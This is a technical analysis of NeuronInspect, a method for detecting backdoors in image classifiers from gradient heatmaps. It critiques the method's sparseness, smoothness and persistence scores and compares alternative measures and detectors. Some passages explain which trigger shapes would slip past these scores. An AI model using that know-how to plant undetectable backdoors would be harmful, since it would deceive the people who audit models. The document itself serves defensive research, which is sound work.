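A label can have a compact, constant heatmap even if nobody attacked the network. In the X-ray experiment, the network relied on a small tag much as a trojaned network relies on a patch. A hospital could create such a network by accident if it tagged only some of its images. The network's owner cannot tell a planted trigger from an accidental shortcut by the heatmap alone, but would probably want to know about both.

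Heatmaps can also highlight something that the network doesn't use. Adebayo and colleagues put the tag on images, computed heatmaps for normal networks that did not depend on it, and compared these maps with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. For guided backpropagation, the similarity was 0.61 on the bone-age task, 0.63 on the knee X-rays and 0.81 on the dogs. A date stamp in the corner of every test photograph might therefore produce compact, steady maps in a classifier that has no trojan. If this affected all labels equally, NeuronInspect would not raise an alarm, because no label would stand out. It could cause a false alarm if the effect were much stronger for one label than for the rest.

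### What the clipping does to inactive units

In the second toy model, the backdoor's ReLU unit is inactive on the clean image, and the ordinary backward pass stops there. Whether rectified saliency also stops there depends on how NeuronInspect clips gradients. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, define the three usual rules, which differ in when a ReLU unit lets the backward signal through:

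| ReLU unit and signal | Plain gradient | Deconvolution | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active unit, positive signal | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Active unit, negative signal | Passes | Stops | Stops |
| Inactive unit, positive signal | Stops | Passes | Stops |
| Inactive unit, negative signal | Stops | Stops | Stops |

As *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) explains, the plain gradient blocks signals based on the image's activity in the lower layers, deconvolution blocks them based on the gradients arriving from the higher layers, and guided backpropagation uses both.

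Huang and colleagues write that they clip negative gradients and propagate only positive ones, which fits both deconvolution and guided backpropagation. Guided backpropagation is the more natural reading because they present the method as a modification of the plain gradient, which blocks inactive units, but their description doesn't rule out deconvolution.

On the clean image in the second toy model, a signal of +20 arrives at an inactive unit. Guided backpropagation blocks the signal, so the patch gets a gradient of zero. Deconvolution lets it through, so each patch pixel gets 20/9, as it would if the trigger were present. NeuronInspect therefore finds this backdoor only if its method is read as deconvolution.

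However, deconvolution passes positive signals through every inactive unit, including those that belong to legitimate features of the other labels. In a network whose only nonlinear units are ReLUs, the deconvolution map does not depend on the image. Every label would then be perfectly persistent, so persistence could not distinguish the target from the other labels.

Many image networks also contain max-pooling layers, which keep the largest value in each small window and send the backward signal only to the unit that supplied it. Nie and colleagues show that a deconvolution map depends on the image because of these layers. The layers also bring back some of the blocking. If an inactive backdoor unit shares a window with an active unit, the active unit has the larger value, so the backdoor unit receives no signal. With max-pooling, deconvolution can therefore miss the dormant backdoor as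 well.

### Heatmaps that partly redraw the image

Clipping negative gradients makes heatmaps cleaner, but there is good evidence that it also makes them depend less on what the network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested this by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output and moving towards the image. A useful heatmap should change as the network loses what it learned. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps did change, but the guided backpropagation maps stayed the same throughout and looked much like the output of an edge detector, which does not use labels.

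In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the labels. The plain gradient maps again changed substantially. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, even though the network had learned nothing about digits in general. They concluded that methods that fail these tests are unsuitable for finding faults in a model.

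Part of the first result was wrong. *What Do Adversarially Robust Models Look At?* (2019) repeated the weight test and found that guided backpropagation does depend on the network's weights. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) traced the discrepancy to a bug that had kept the maps identical when the early layers changed. In its own tests, guided backpropagation and deconvolution still did not depend on the later layers. This finding is more damaging for NeuronInspect because the last layer contains the weights that distinguish one label from another.

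Nie and colleagues explain why clipping tends to copy the image. Take an image of two pixels with values (1, 0). A ReLU unit is active only if its weights match the image to some extent, so suppose four units are active, two with weights (1, 1) and two with weights (1, −1). In each pair, one unit raises a label's logit and the other lowers it by the same amount. The plain gradient adds all four contributions, which cancel to (0, 0). Guided backpropagation drops the negative signals and gets (1, 1) + (1, −1) = (2, 0), a brighter copy of the image. If the units in each pair swap roles, as they might for another label, the result is the same.

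They proved that this happens in a simple convolutional network with random weights and enough filters. Filters are small pattern detectors, and about a thousand are enough for a close copy if each covers 3 by 3 colour pixels. Trained filters respond mainly to edges and other patterns, so a trained network redraws only part of the picture. The copying persists when the label changes. Across 10,000 photographs, switching the label in a trained VGG-16 changed guided backpropagation maps far less than plain gradient maps. The researchers also altered a photograph of a panda slightly so that the network called it a busby, a kind of fur hat. This changed the plain gradient map a great deal but had little effect on the guided map.

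Sixt and colleagues replaced the signal at the output with random numbers and passed it backwards through VGG-16 and ResNet-50. With most of the modified methods, different random signals became nearly the same pattern by the time they reached the early layers. Sixt and colleagues suggest that researchers overlooked this because the standard test photographs usually contain one object. A map that outlines the object looks right for the predicted label, and few people check the maps for other labels.

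Zheng and colleagues interpret guided backpropagation more favourably. In their view, its maps show which information in the image the network uses, not how important each pixel is. Replacing the later weights with random ones leaves the map similar because random weights can still pass that information back. Removing most of the weights degraded the maps much more, so the method does respond to some changes in the network. In trained networks, the maps also kept the outline of a bird and lost the branches and leaves behind it. On triggered images, they correctly highlighted the backdoor.

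This defence helps someone who has a triggered image, but it is less useful to NeuronInspect. If the map shows which information in the image the network uses, a clean image's map cannot show a trigger that isn't in the image. At most, it could highlight ordinary content that happens to activate part of the backdoor. The criticism also continues in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, which gives guided backpropagation as its example of a method that fails sanity checks and lists flat gradients, the problem in the second toy model, as a reason saliency maps miss important features.

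NeuronInspect nevertheless flagged the right label in its own tests, so something in its maps must have differed between labels. The maps may have differed because Huang and colleagues used models for handwritten digits and traffic signs, while most of the evidence that labels' maps look alike comes from much larger networks. The maps may also differ in strength even when they have the same shape. Both Nie and colleagues and Sixt and colleagues rescale the maps before comparing them, which removes any difference in strength. Huang and colleagues describe no such rescaling, and their sparseness score adds up the map's absolute values. A target label could therefore get a low score because its whole map is faint, even if the map is not concentrated on the trigger.

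## Sparseness and smoothness of a heatmap

If a target label's heatmap covers only the trigger, it should be concentrated in a few pixels, and those pixels should lie next to each other. In NeuronInspect, Huang and colleagues score these two properties as sparseness and smoothness, and they count an unusually low score on either as a sign of a trojan.

### The sparseness score

The sparseness of a heatmap M is the sum of the absolute values of its pixels, which mathematicians call its L1 norm:

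sparseness(M) = sum of |M(i, j)| over all rows i and columns j

A map of four pixels with the values 0, 1, 3 and 5 has a sparseness of 9.

The name "sparseness" is confusing because the score rises as the map fills up. Huang and colleagues write that the target label's map should be "least sparse", which must mean that it should have the lowest score, although in ordinary English it would mean that the map is spread over the whole image. They expect the map to highlight only the trigger's location, and they say that this gives "a small sparseness". Their outlier test fits this reading because it looks only for unusually low scores, and they call the target's maps sparse in their poster.

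The L1 norm works reasonably well in Neural Cleanse, where Wang and colleagues apply it to the mask of a reconstructed trigger. No mask value can exceed 1, and fading the whole mask would stop the altered images from receiving the suspect label. Neither limit applies to a heatmap, since a gradient can have any size and one label's whole map can be fainter than another's.

### Size and concentration

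If one pixel in a 4 by 4 heatmap has the value 8 and the rest are zero, the score is 8. If all sixteen pixels have the value 0.5, the score is also 8, although the first map is as concentrated as possible and the second is flat. Halving every value in the flat map lowers its score to 4, so it counts as sparser than the map with a single bright pixel. Huang and colleagues do not discuss this problem, but it follows from their formula.

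A blank map scores 0, so it counts as the sparsest. *DeepHoyer* (2019), a paper on training neural networks with fewer active weights, notes more generally that the L1 norm has its only minimum where every value is zero. If a backdoor is dormant on clean images, the target label's score depends entirely on its ordinary features.

The L1 norm of a plain gradient measures how sensitive the label's logit is to small changes in the image. If every pixel may change by up to 0.01, the logit can rise by at most about 0.01 times the norm. A low score therefore means that small changes anywhere in the image barely affect the logit.

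It isn't obvious that a target label should be insensitive in this way. Suppose ordinary features give every label's map a total of 40, and the backdoor adds 10 on the trigger's pixels. The target label then scores 50, the highest, and a test for low scores misses it. For the target to have the lowest score, its ordinary features must produce weaker gradients than the other labels' features do. If they contributed only 20, the total would be 30. Poisoned training might weaken these gradients, because the network can recognise many of the images with the target label by the trigger alone. Huang and colleagues do not investigate this possibility.

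### Measures that ignore brightness

Researchers in signal processing have long needed to measure how concentrated a set of values is. *Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (Hurley and Rickard, 2008) tests fifteen such measures against six criteria. Four come from the economics of inequality, so the paper describes all six in terms of money, with a society in which one person owns everything as the perfectly sparse case.

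- **Robin Hood:** taking from a richer person and giving to a poorer one lowers sparsity.
- **Scaling:** multiplying everyone's wealth by the same factor leaves it unchanged.
- **Rising Tide:** giving everyone the same amount lowers it.
- **Cloning:** adding an exact copy of the population leaves it unchanged.
- **Bill Gates:** making one very rich person even richer raises it.
- **Babies:** adding people with no money raises it.

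The L1 norm, with its sign reversed so that a higher value means a sparser heatmap, meets only the Rising Tide criterion. Two of the other measures meet many more.

The first comes from Hoyer, in *Non-negative matrix factorization with sparseness constraints*, and compares the L1 norm with the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared values. For a map of n pixels,

Hoyer's measure = (√n − L1/L2) / (√n − 1)

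For the 4-by-4 map whose only nonzero pixel is 8, both norms are 8, so the measure is (4 − 1)/3 = 1. The flat map of 0.5s has an L1 norm of 8 and an L2 norm of 2, so the measure is (4 − 4)/3 = 0. Halving every value in the flat map halves both norms, so the measure stays at 0.

The Gini index, which economists use for inequality of wealth, starts by sorting the absolute values from smallest to largest. If v(k) is the k-th smallest,

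Gini index = 1 − 2 × sum over k of [v(k)/L1 × (n − k + 0.5)/n]

The flat map again scores 0, whatever its brightness. The map with a single bright pixel scores 15/16, or about 0.94. With one bright pixel among n, the index is 1 − 1/n, so it is very close to 1 for a full-sized image.

The table shows all three measures for a four-pixel map and four altered versions of it. Most of the examples come from Hurley and Rickard.

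| Pixel values | Change | L1 norm | Hoyer's measure | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 3, 5 | Original map | 9 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| 0, 2, 3, 4 | Brightest pixel gives 1 to a dim one | 9 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| 0, 2, 6, 10 | Every value doubles | 18 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| 1, 2, 4, 6 | Every value rises by 1 | 13 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| 0, 1, 3, 20 | Brightest pixel gets much brighter | 24 | 0.81 | 0.65 |

The L1 norm is most misleading in the last row. The other two measures show that the map has become much more concentrated, but its L1 norm has risen from 9 to 24, which under NeuronInspect would count as evidence against a trojan.

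The Gini index meets all six criteria. Hoyer's measure fails only Cloning, which doesn't matter when comparing the labels of one network, because all their heatmaps have the same number of pixels. *A New Family of Poisson Non-negative Matrix Factorization Methods* (2026) says that Hoyer's measure arguably measures skewness (how lopsided the distribution of values is), but uses it because rescaling doesn't affect it.

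Researchers who study heatmaps now often use the Gini index. *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (2018), *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?* (2025), *H-Sets* (2026) and *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) all apply it to attribution maps. These papers judge explanations, for example by how easily people can understand them, so they do not establish that a target label's map has a high Gini index. The index is still a ready-made replacement for NeuronInspect's score.

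### The L1 norm in trigger inversion

The L1 norm has proved a weak basis for an outlier test even in trigger inversion, where it makes more sense. In *TABOR*, a refinement of Neural Cleanse, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2019) criticize its "extremely poor distinguishability" between real and false triggers. Instead of summing the values in the reconstructed trigger, they set every positive value to 1 and calculate the share of the image the trigger covers. This score is one part of a longer formula and doesn't depend on the trigger's strength.

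The same trick would not work directly on a heatmap, because a noisy gradient is slightly above zero at many pixels. For this reason, Hurley and Rickard reject counting non-zero values in noisy data. Counting only the pixels above some threshold is possible, but the result depends heavily on the threshold.

In *Towards Inspecting and Eliminating Trojan Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, a later version of the TABOR paper, Guo, Wang and colleagues reconstructed triggers from 100 trojaned models with Neural Cleanse and ran two outlier tests on them. The test based on the L1 norm flagged the target label and no other in 38 models. A test based on a new score found it in 81, using the same reconstructed triggers. The new score combines how often the trigger works with how much of it an explanation method can remove as irrelevant. A heatmap on a clean image has no equivalent of either quantity,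 so NeuronInspect could not adopt this score directly. The experiment is still good evidence that a detector can fail because its score summarises the right information badly.

### The smoothness score

None of the sparsity measures depends on where the bright pixels are. *Quantitative Metrics for Evaluating Explanations of Video DeepFake Detectors* (2022) notes this about the Gini index of a heatmap, and it is also true of the L1 norm and Hoyer's measure. Shuffling a heatmap's pixels does not change any of these scores.

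Huang and colleagues therefore add a second score, on the assumption that a trigger is usually one compact shape. They pass the heatmap through a Laplacian filter, which compares each pixel with its neighbours, and take the L1 norm of the result. They do not specify the exact filter. A common version gives the centre pixel a weight of −4 and the pixels above, below, left and right of it a weight of 1:

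L(i, j) = M(i−1, j) + M(i+1, j) + M(i, j−1) + M(i, j+1) − 4 M(i, j)

smoothness(M) = sum of |L(i, j)| over all rows i and columns j

The smoothness score is also confusingly named, because it measures roughness. When Huang and colleagues say that the target's map should be "most smooth", they mean that it should have the lowest smoothness score.

Consider a 2-by-2 block of ones on a background of zeros. Each pixel in the block has two bright neighbours, so the filter gives 2 − 4 = −2, and the absolute values for the four pixels add up to 8. The eight dark pixels along the sides of the block have one bright neighbour each and contribute another 8, which makes the smoothness score 16. If the four ones are far apart, each contributes 4 at its own pixel and 1 at each of its four neighbours, for a total of 32. Both maps have the same L1 norm, Hoyer's measure and Gini index, so the smoothness score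 adds information to these measures.

A flat map scores 0, except possibly at the edges of the image, where the score depends on how the software fills in the missing neighbours. The inside of any solid block also scores 0, so only its boundary adds to the score. A square block of ones, k pixels wide, scores 8k, which is twice its perimeter. An even slope, such as a row with the values 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, scores 0 along its length because each pixel equals the average of its neighbours.

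The first version of TABOR, by Guo and colleagues, also penalises scattered triggers, but it adds up the squared differences between adjacent pixels. Unlike the Laplacian score, this sum responds to an even slope. It is 8 for the block and 16 for the four separate pixels, so the separate pixels are twice as rough by this measure, as they are by the Laplacian score.

A low smoothness score is also not specific to triggers. Huang and colleagues took the idea partly from research on training network filters to correspond to parts of objects, and they look for a map that covers such a part. A clean traffic-sign classifier may recognise a speed-limit sign mainly by one digit, which is compact like a trigger, so that label could have a smoother map than the others.

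### Low scores from faint maps

Doubling every value in a heatmap doubles both scores. A pixel can add at most eight times its absolute value to the smoothness score, because it counts four times at its own position and once at each of its four neighbours. The smoothness score therefore can't exceed eight times the sparseness score, so a faint map always has a low score on both.

This can put two labels in the wrong order. Suppose label A's map is a 2-by-2 block of ones, while label B's has four separate pixels of 0.25.

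| | Sparseness | Smoothness | Smoothness divided by sparseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label A: compact and bright | 4 | 16 | 4 |
| Label B: scattered and faint | 1 | 8 | 8 |

Label B scores lower than label A in both columns that NeuronInspect uses, so it looks more like a target, even though its map is no more concentrated than A's and is more scattered. Label A, with the compact map, ranks first only in the last column, where brightness cancels out.

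A clean label could have a faint map for two reasons. First, its weights in the last layer might be small, perhaps because it had few training images. In most classifiers, the logit is a weighted sum of the features in that layer, so halving a label's weights halves its whole heatmap. Second, the inspector's clean images might activate few of the features that the label depends on. Either could cause a false alarm in a network with no trojan. These are possible causes worked out from the formulas, and Huang and colleagues do not measure how often they occur.

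Agreement between sparseness and smoothness is therefore weaker evidence than it may seem. When one label has the lowest score on both, the reason may be just that its map is faint, so the two scores are not necessarily separate clues. Neither score flagged the target label in the one model where Huang and colleagues tested them separately.

Changing the brightness of every label's heatmap by the same factor doesn't change how either score ranks the labels. Measuring pixels from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, for example, divides every gradient by 255 but leaves the order the same. The scale matters when NeuronInspect adds these sums to the persistence score, which counts pixels and doesn't shrink in the same way. Huang and colleagues multiply each score by a weight before adding them, and their weights for any one dataset differ by at most a factor of ten. trojanvision's *model_inspection*,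 the documentation for TrojanZoo's version of NeuronInspect, gives default weights of 0.00001 for sparseness and smoothness and 1 for persistence. The documentation doesn't explain the difference, but raw sums of very different sizes would account for it.

### Normalising the maps

The inspector could separate the two explanations for a low score by rescaling every label's map to the same strength, recomputing the scores and checking whether the target label still stands out.

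Dividing each map by its own L1 norm gives every label a sparseness of exactly 1, which makes that score useless, but it turns the smoothness score into the ratio in the last column above. Dividing by the brightest pixel keeps some information about sparseness. In the 4-by-4 example, the map with a single bright pixel then scores 1 and the flat map scores 16, regardless of their original brightness. But this makes the result depend heavily on one pixel, which may be noise. Hoyer's measure and the Gini index avoid that problem and need no separate rescaling.

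If the target label still stood out after normalisation, its heatmap would have an unusual shape, as Huang and colleagues suppose. Otherwise, NeuronInspect would have been detecting a faint map. The method might still be useful if poisoning reliably weakens the target label's gradients, but the heatmap would not have found the trigger, and any clean label with weak gradients could be flagged by mistake. Huang and colleagues do not report such a comparison.

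Normalisation can also mislead when a label's map is almost blank, because rescaling amplifies the small values that remain and can make a few pixels of numerical noise look like a highly concentrated map. For a completely blank map, Hoyer's measure and the Gini index require division by zero. A careful inspector would therefore record each map's strength as well as its shape.

### Triggers that are neither small nor compact

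Both scores also assume that the trigger is small and compact, but many triggers are not. *Backdoor Attack with Sparse and Invisible Trigger* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2023) notes that triggers that add a faint pattern usually change almost every pixel. TrojanZoo (Pang and colleagues) also allows patterns that are random or computed from the image itself. One of its attacks uses the reflection of another photograph as the trigger, so the trigger's shape depends on what that photograph shows.

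The toy model in which the target logit contains 10 times the trigger's average brightness can show how the scores respond to different shapes. Its total gradient is always 10, shared equally among the trigger's pixels. The table gives the scores calculated for that gradient alone on a 32-by-32 greyscale image, ignoring effects at the edges. They were not measured on a trained network.

| Where the gradient falls | Sparseness | Smoothness | Hoyer's measure | Gini index |
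|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 10 | 80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3-by-3 patch | 10 | 26.7 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Nine separate pixels | 10 | 80 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| 8-by-8 patch | 10 | 10 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Outline of an 8-by-8 patch | 10 | 40 | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| Whole image, evenly | 10 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Whole image, as a fine chessboard | 10 | 80 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

NeuronInspect's sparseness score is 10 in every row, so it cannot distinguish a one-pixel trigger from one that covers the entire image. This helps detect large triggers, because the score doesn't rise with their size. It also means that detecting a translucent whole-image trigger, as Huang and colleagues report doing for one model, is not evidence that the heatmap was sparse. A detector that used Hoyer's measure or the Gini index would better measure how concentrated the heatmap is, but it would give an even, whole-image trigger the lowest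 possible value and probably miss it.

The smoothness score has the opposite problem with very small triggers. A single pixel is the most compact trigger possible, yet it scores 80, the same as nine scattered pixels. One-pixel triggers are realistic, since Pang and colleagues found they often succeed more than 95% of the time. Larger solid patches do better on this score because the same total gradient produces smaller steps at the boundary.

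The smoothness score for a large patch depends heavily on whether the heatmap fills it in. Lin and colleagues found that plain gradients on triggered images showed only the edges. If a clean image's map does the same, an 8-by-8 patch scores 40 for smoothness instead of 10.

For whole-image triggers, the smoothness score depends on the pattern's texture. An even tint scores 0 and a fine chessboard scores 80. A faint photograph blended into every image would probably score in between, because it has both even areas and sharp edges.

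An attacker who wants to avoid notice may spread the trigger over more of the image, because many attacks work poorly with a patch that is both small and faint. When Pang and colleagues varied the width of a trigger from 2 to 5 pixels, the success rate of most attacks rose by less than 10%. Transparency had a much bigger effect, and most attacks with a 3-by-3 trigger became far less successful once its transparency passed 0.6.

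The TABOR papers show how easily assumptions about a trigger's shape enter a detector. In the first version, Guo and colleagues considered only triggers that were geometric shapes or common symbols in the corner of an image. They observed that the false triggers produced by trigger inversion were often scattered or too large, and added penalties for both. This contrast was partly a result of their choice of real triggers, which were all compact. In the later version, they dropped the penalty for scattered triggers and kept the one for size. They also say that their new outlier score assumes nothing about a trigger's size, shape or position.

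Both scores use one heatmap at a time, so neither measures whether a highlighted spot moves from image to image. The spot might move if the attacker trained the network with a patch at random positions.

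## Persistence of a heatmap across images

If the trigger always sits in the same corner, it could leave a bright spot in that corner of the target label's heatmap, whatever the image shows. Huang and colleagues call a label's heatmap persistent when it stays nearly identical from one clean image to the next. Their third score measures persistence by comparing one label's heatmaps across several images.

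### The XOR score

The inspector computes the label's heatmap on k clean images. A threshold then turns each map into a grid of pixels that are either on (1) or off (0). The program combines the grids with exclusive or (XOR), an operation that gives 1 if two values differ and 0 if they match, and counts the pixels left on:

persistence(M₁, …, Mₖ) = number of pixels on in T(M₁) XOR T(M₂) XOR … XOR T(Mₖ)

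Here T is the thresholding. For the five-pixel maps 1 1 0 0 1 and 1 0 0 1 1, the XOR is 0 1 0 1 0, so the score is 2. A steady map has a low persistence score, which is the opposite of what the name suggests, as with the other two scores.

Huang and colleagues state neither the threshold nor k, though either choice can change the result completely. Their poster mentions only a few clean examples, and the paper's appendix shows heatmaps for two images. According to the trojanvision documentation, TrojanZoo's version of the method has the settings "thre" (default 0) and "sample_ratio" (default 0.1). The documentation explains neither, though "thre" is presumably the threshold.

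### Odd and even numbers of images

For two images, the formula counts the pixels on which the maps disagree, as intended. For more than two, it counts the pixels that are on in an odd number of maps, because each map in which a pixel is on flips that pixel's result.

Suppose the target label's map highlights only the nine pixels of a 3-by-3 trigger on every image. The maps agree perfectly, but the score is 0 with four images and 9 with five. Conversely, a pixel that is on in two of four maps adds nothing to the score, although it is about as inconsistent as possible.

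With small triggers and an odd k, the nine extra points may not matter, since other labels' scores could be much higher. Large triggers are a bigger problem. Huang and colleagues planted squares as large as 14 by 14 pixels, and a map that highlights a whole square of that size on each of three images scores 196. If another label's map highlights a random 5% of a 32-by-32 image each time, its expected score over three images is about 139. This lower score makes the random map look more persistent than the constant one.

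An even k avoids this error, and k = 2 removes the parity problem entirely. But two images give only one comparison, and the result may depend heavily on which two the inspector picked.

### More images, less information

Adding images normally makes a measurement more reliable. With XOR it can do the reverse. Suppose each pixel is on with probability p, independently from image to image, and let q be the expected share of pixels left on so far. The next map turns on a share p of the pixels that were off and turns off a share p of those that were on, so

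new q = q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p

This is the same as saying that 1 − 2q shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2p with every map. Before the first map q is 0, so after k maps

expected share left on = (1 − (1 − 2p)ᵏ) / 2

| Chance that a pixel is on | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| 10% | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| 30% | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.18 | 0.76 | 0.45 |

As k grows, the expected share in every row approaches one half. At k = 10, a label with 2% stray pixels is still easy to tell from one with 10%, but at k = 100 their expected shares are 0.49 and 0.50. A map with no stray pixels would keep its score of 0 for any even k, but real gradients rarely produce such a map.

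TrojanZoo's defaults could have this problem. If "sample_ratio" means the share of available images used, a collection of 10,000 would yield 1,000 maps per label. A threshold of 0 would also turn on every pixel with even a tiny positive gradient. If about half the pixels in each map, varying at random, have a positive gradient, the expected score is half the image for every k, including 2.

### Blank maps and the choice of threshold

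A blank map never changes, so its persistence score is 0, the best possible. If the inspector uses one fixed threshold for all labels, a faint map may have no pixels above the threshold and so count as blank. Brightness therefore affects persistence too, although the score adds up pixels rather than gradients. A label with weak gradients could get low scores for sparseness, smoothness and persistence even if its heatmap has no spot that stays in place across images.

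The threshold also hides differences in strength. With a threshold of 0.5, a pixel that goes from 0.49 to 0.51 counts as a change, while one that goes from 0.51 to 5 doesn't.

One remedy is to set the threshold separately for each map, for instance so that the brightest 5% of pixels are always on. The maps for every label then have the same number of "on" pixels to compare across images, and no map is blank unless the network's gradient is zero everywhere. As with normalisation, though, the brightest pixels of a nearly blank map may just be numerical noise.

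### Two better measures of agreement

The simplest repair is to keep XOR but apply it to two maps at a time. The inspector counts the disagreements for every pair of images and averages the counts. A pixel that is on in c of the k maps adds

2c(k − c) / (k(k − 1))

to this mean pairwise distance. That is zero if the pixel is always on or always off, and largest if it is on half the time. For pixels that are on at random, the expected share is 2p(1 − p) whatever the number of images. With p = 0.1 it stays at 0.18, so more images make the estimate steadier without moving it.

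The Jaccard index is another option. It is the intersection over union of the bright pixels in two maps. Lin and colleagues used the same measure for rectangles around a trigger. The table shows each measure's value for some simple sets of maps. Every row has four maps except the second, which has three.

| Pixels that are on | XOR score | Mean pairwise distance | Mean Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|
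| The same nine in every map | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The same nine in every map (three maps) | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Nine in two maps, nine others in the other two | 0 | 12 | 0.33 |
| Nine new ones in every map | 36 | 18 | 0 |
| The same eight in every map, plus one that moves | 4 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Only one, which moves | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| None | 0 | 0 | Undefined |

The mean pairwise distance fixes the parity problem, but it can't distinguish a steady patch with one stray pixel from a stray pixel alone. The Jaccard index can, because it measures how much of the highlighted area stays in the same place across images. It also doesn't give a blank map a perfect score.

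The persistence index is biased towards maps with many bright pixels. It is about 0.05 for random maps with 10% of their pixels bright and about 0.82 for those with 90% bright. Setting the threshold so that every map has the same number of bright pixels removes most of this bias.

Huang and colleagues tried mean squared error and structural similarity in place of XOR, but preferred XOR. They did not try either of the measures in the table, though with two images the mean pairwise distance would equal their score.

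None of these measures works if the spot moves between images. If a 3-by-3 patch shifts sideways by one pixel, its Jaccard index with the original position falls to 0.5, and a shift of three pixels reduces it to 0. The measures could therefore miss a backdoor whose trigger had random positions during training. The distance that Schulth and colleagues used to sort training images ignores position, so it would be small between maps that show the same spot in different places. It might also be small between any two clean maps that happen to contain a small blob.

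### Other reasons for a steady heatmap

Simonyan and colleagues distinguish saliency maps, which are specific to one image, from pictures that show what a network has learned about a label in general. A perfectly persistent saliency map is in effect the second kind, because it gives information only about the label. The feature it highlights might be a trigger, but there are several more ordinary possibilities.

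Many datasets centre the object. In pictures of handwritten digits, the digit sits in the middle of a black square, and a 6 differs from a 5 partly by a stroke at the lower left that closes the loop. A clean classifier could highlight that spot for the label "6" on nearly every image. A fixed camera has a similar effect, since the background never moves. Reese and colleagues give the example of a network that learns to associate cows with grass. Grass is usually in the lower half of a photograph, so the heatmap for "cow" might highlight that area in image after image.

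The edges of the image are also in the same place every time. Most convolutional networks surround the image with zeros so that the filters can reach the border. With 3-by-3 filters, an interior pixel falls under nine filter positions, an edge pixel under six and a corner pixel under four. Border pixels therefore have fewer routes to the output, which tends to weaken their gradients in every image. *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019) applied what it calls a padding trick to its heatmaps, so border effects probably occur in practice. They complicate detection because researchers often put triggers in the corners, as Huang and colleagues did.

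The explanation method can produce persistence as well. In a linear classifier, the gradient of a logit is that label's weights, so each label's map is the same for every image. Nie and colleagues proved that deconvolution maps look like random noise in a three-layer network with random weights and enough filters. If ReLUs are the network's only nonlinearities, this meaningless noise is perfectly persistent across images.

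*Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, calls guided backpropagation "not class discriminative". The method partly redraws the input image, so the maps for all the labels change together when the image changes. The persistence score then depends mostly on how similar the inspector's photographs are to each other. Ten pictures of round signs would give steadier maps than a mixture of round and triangular ones.

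A border effect or an explanation method that ignores the label affects all the labels, so it is more likely to hide the target label than to cause a false alarm. The stroke in the 6 and the grass under the cows, however, could cause a false alarm by making a clean label stand out.

An inspector could rule out some of these explanations by shifting the clean images a few pixels and computing the maps again. A highlight that follows the digit should move with it, while one that marks a fixed trigger position should stay. Border effects would also stay, so this test would not distinguish them from a trigger. Huang and colleagues report no such test.

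### Perturbations that agree across images

In *Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks* (2020), Wang, Zhang and colleagues (not the group that developed Neural Cleanse) used a related idea without heatmaps. They reasoned that a backdoor is a shortcut to the target label, so any small change that pushes an image towards that label will probably use the shortcut. The change that works best for one image should then affect the network in much the same way as a change that works for all images.

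Their detector needs the model's weights and at least one clean image per label. For each suspect label, it goes through four steps:

1. Find a universal perturbation, a single small patch that makes the network change its answer on all images from other labels but not on images of the suspect label. A trigger does exactly this if the suspect label is the target.
2. For each image from another label, find a separate small patch that pushes that image to the suspect label.
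3. Apply the universal patch and the individual patch to separate copies of the image, and record the activity of the network's second-to-last layer for each copy.
4. Compute the cosine similarity between the two records.

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two lists of numbers, regardless of their magnitudes. It is 1 for (1, 2) and (2, 4), and 0 for (1, 0) and (0, 1). In one trojaned network, the similarities for a target label clustered near 1, while those for the network's other labels, and for all the labels of clean networks, were scattered around 0. The detector takes the median, or another fixed percentile, of each label's similarities and flags the label if that value exceeds a threshold.

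The experiments used 85 trojaned and 85 clean networks, trained on small colour photographs, German traffic signs and a nine-label version of ImageNet. The triggers were dots, crosses, triangles and, on ImageNet, watermarks. Using two to five clean images per label, the detector had an AUC of at least 0.99 at every percentile tried. With a threshold of 0.7, it correctly classified 82 of the trojaned networks and 84 of the clean ones, compared with 48 and 54 for Neural Cleanse.

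Another version of the method needs no clean images. It starts from random pictures or pure noise, changes each one to excite the network's neurons as strongly as possible, and checks whether one label's logit rises far more than the others. Its AUC was also 0.99 on ten trojaned and ten clean networks. The changes often revealed the trigger's shape in trojaned networks whatever the starting picture, sometimes in another colour or place, whereas they looked like noise in clean networks.

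In those main tests, the attacker had poisoned at least 10% of the training data. With less poison, both the attack and the detectors became weaker:

| Poisoned share of training data | Attack success rate | AUC with clean images | AUC without clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 1% | 82% | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| 0.7% | 65% | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 0.5% | 30% | 0.82 | 0.70 |

This evidence is much better than the evidence for persistent heatmaps, because it comes from many clean networks as well as many trojaned ones. *Trigger Hunting with a Topological Prior for Trojan Detection* (Hu, Lin and colleagues, 2021) adds some support by citing a detector by Huster and Ekwedike. The detector relies on a similar observation, that a perturbation computed for one image works on other images more often if the model is trojaned.

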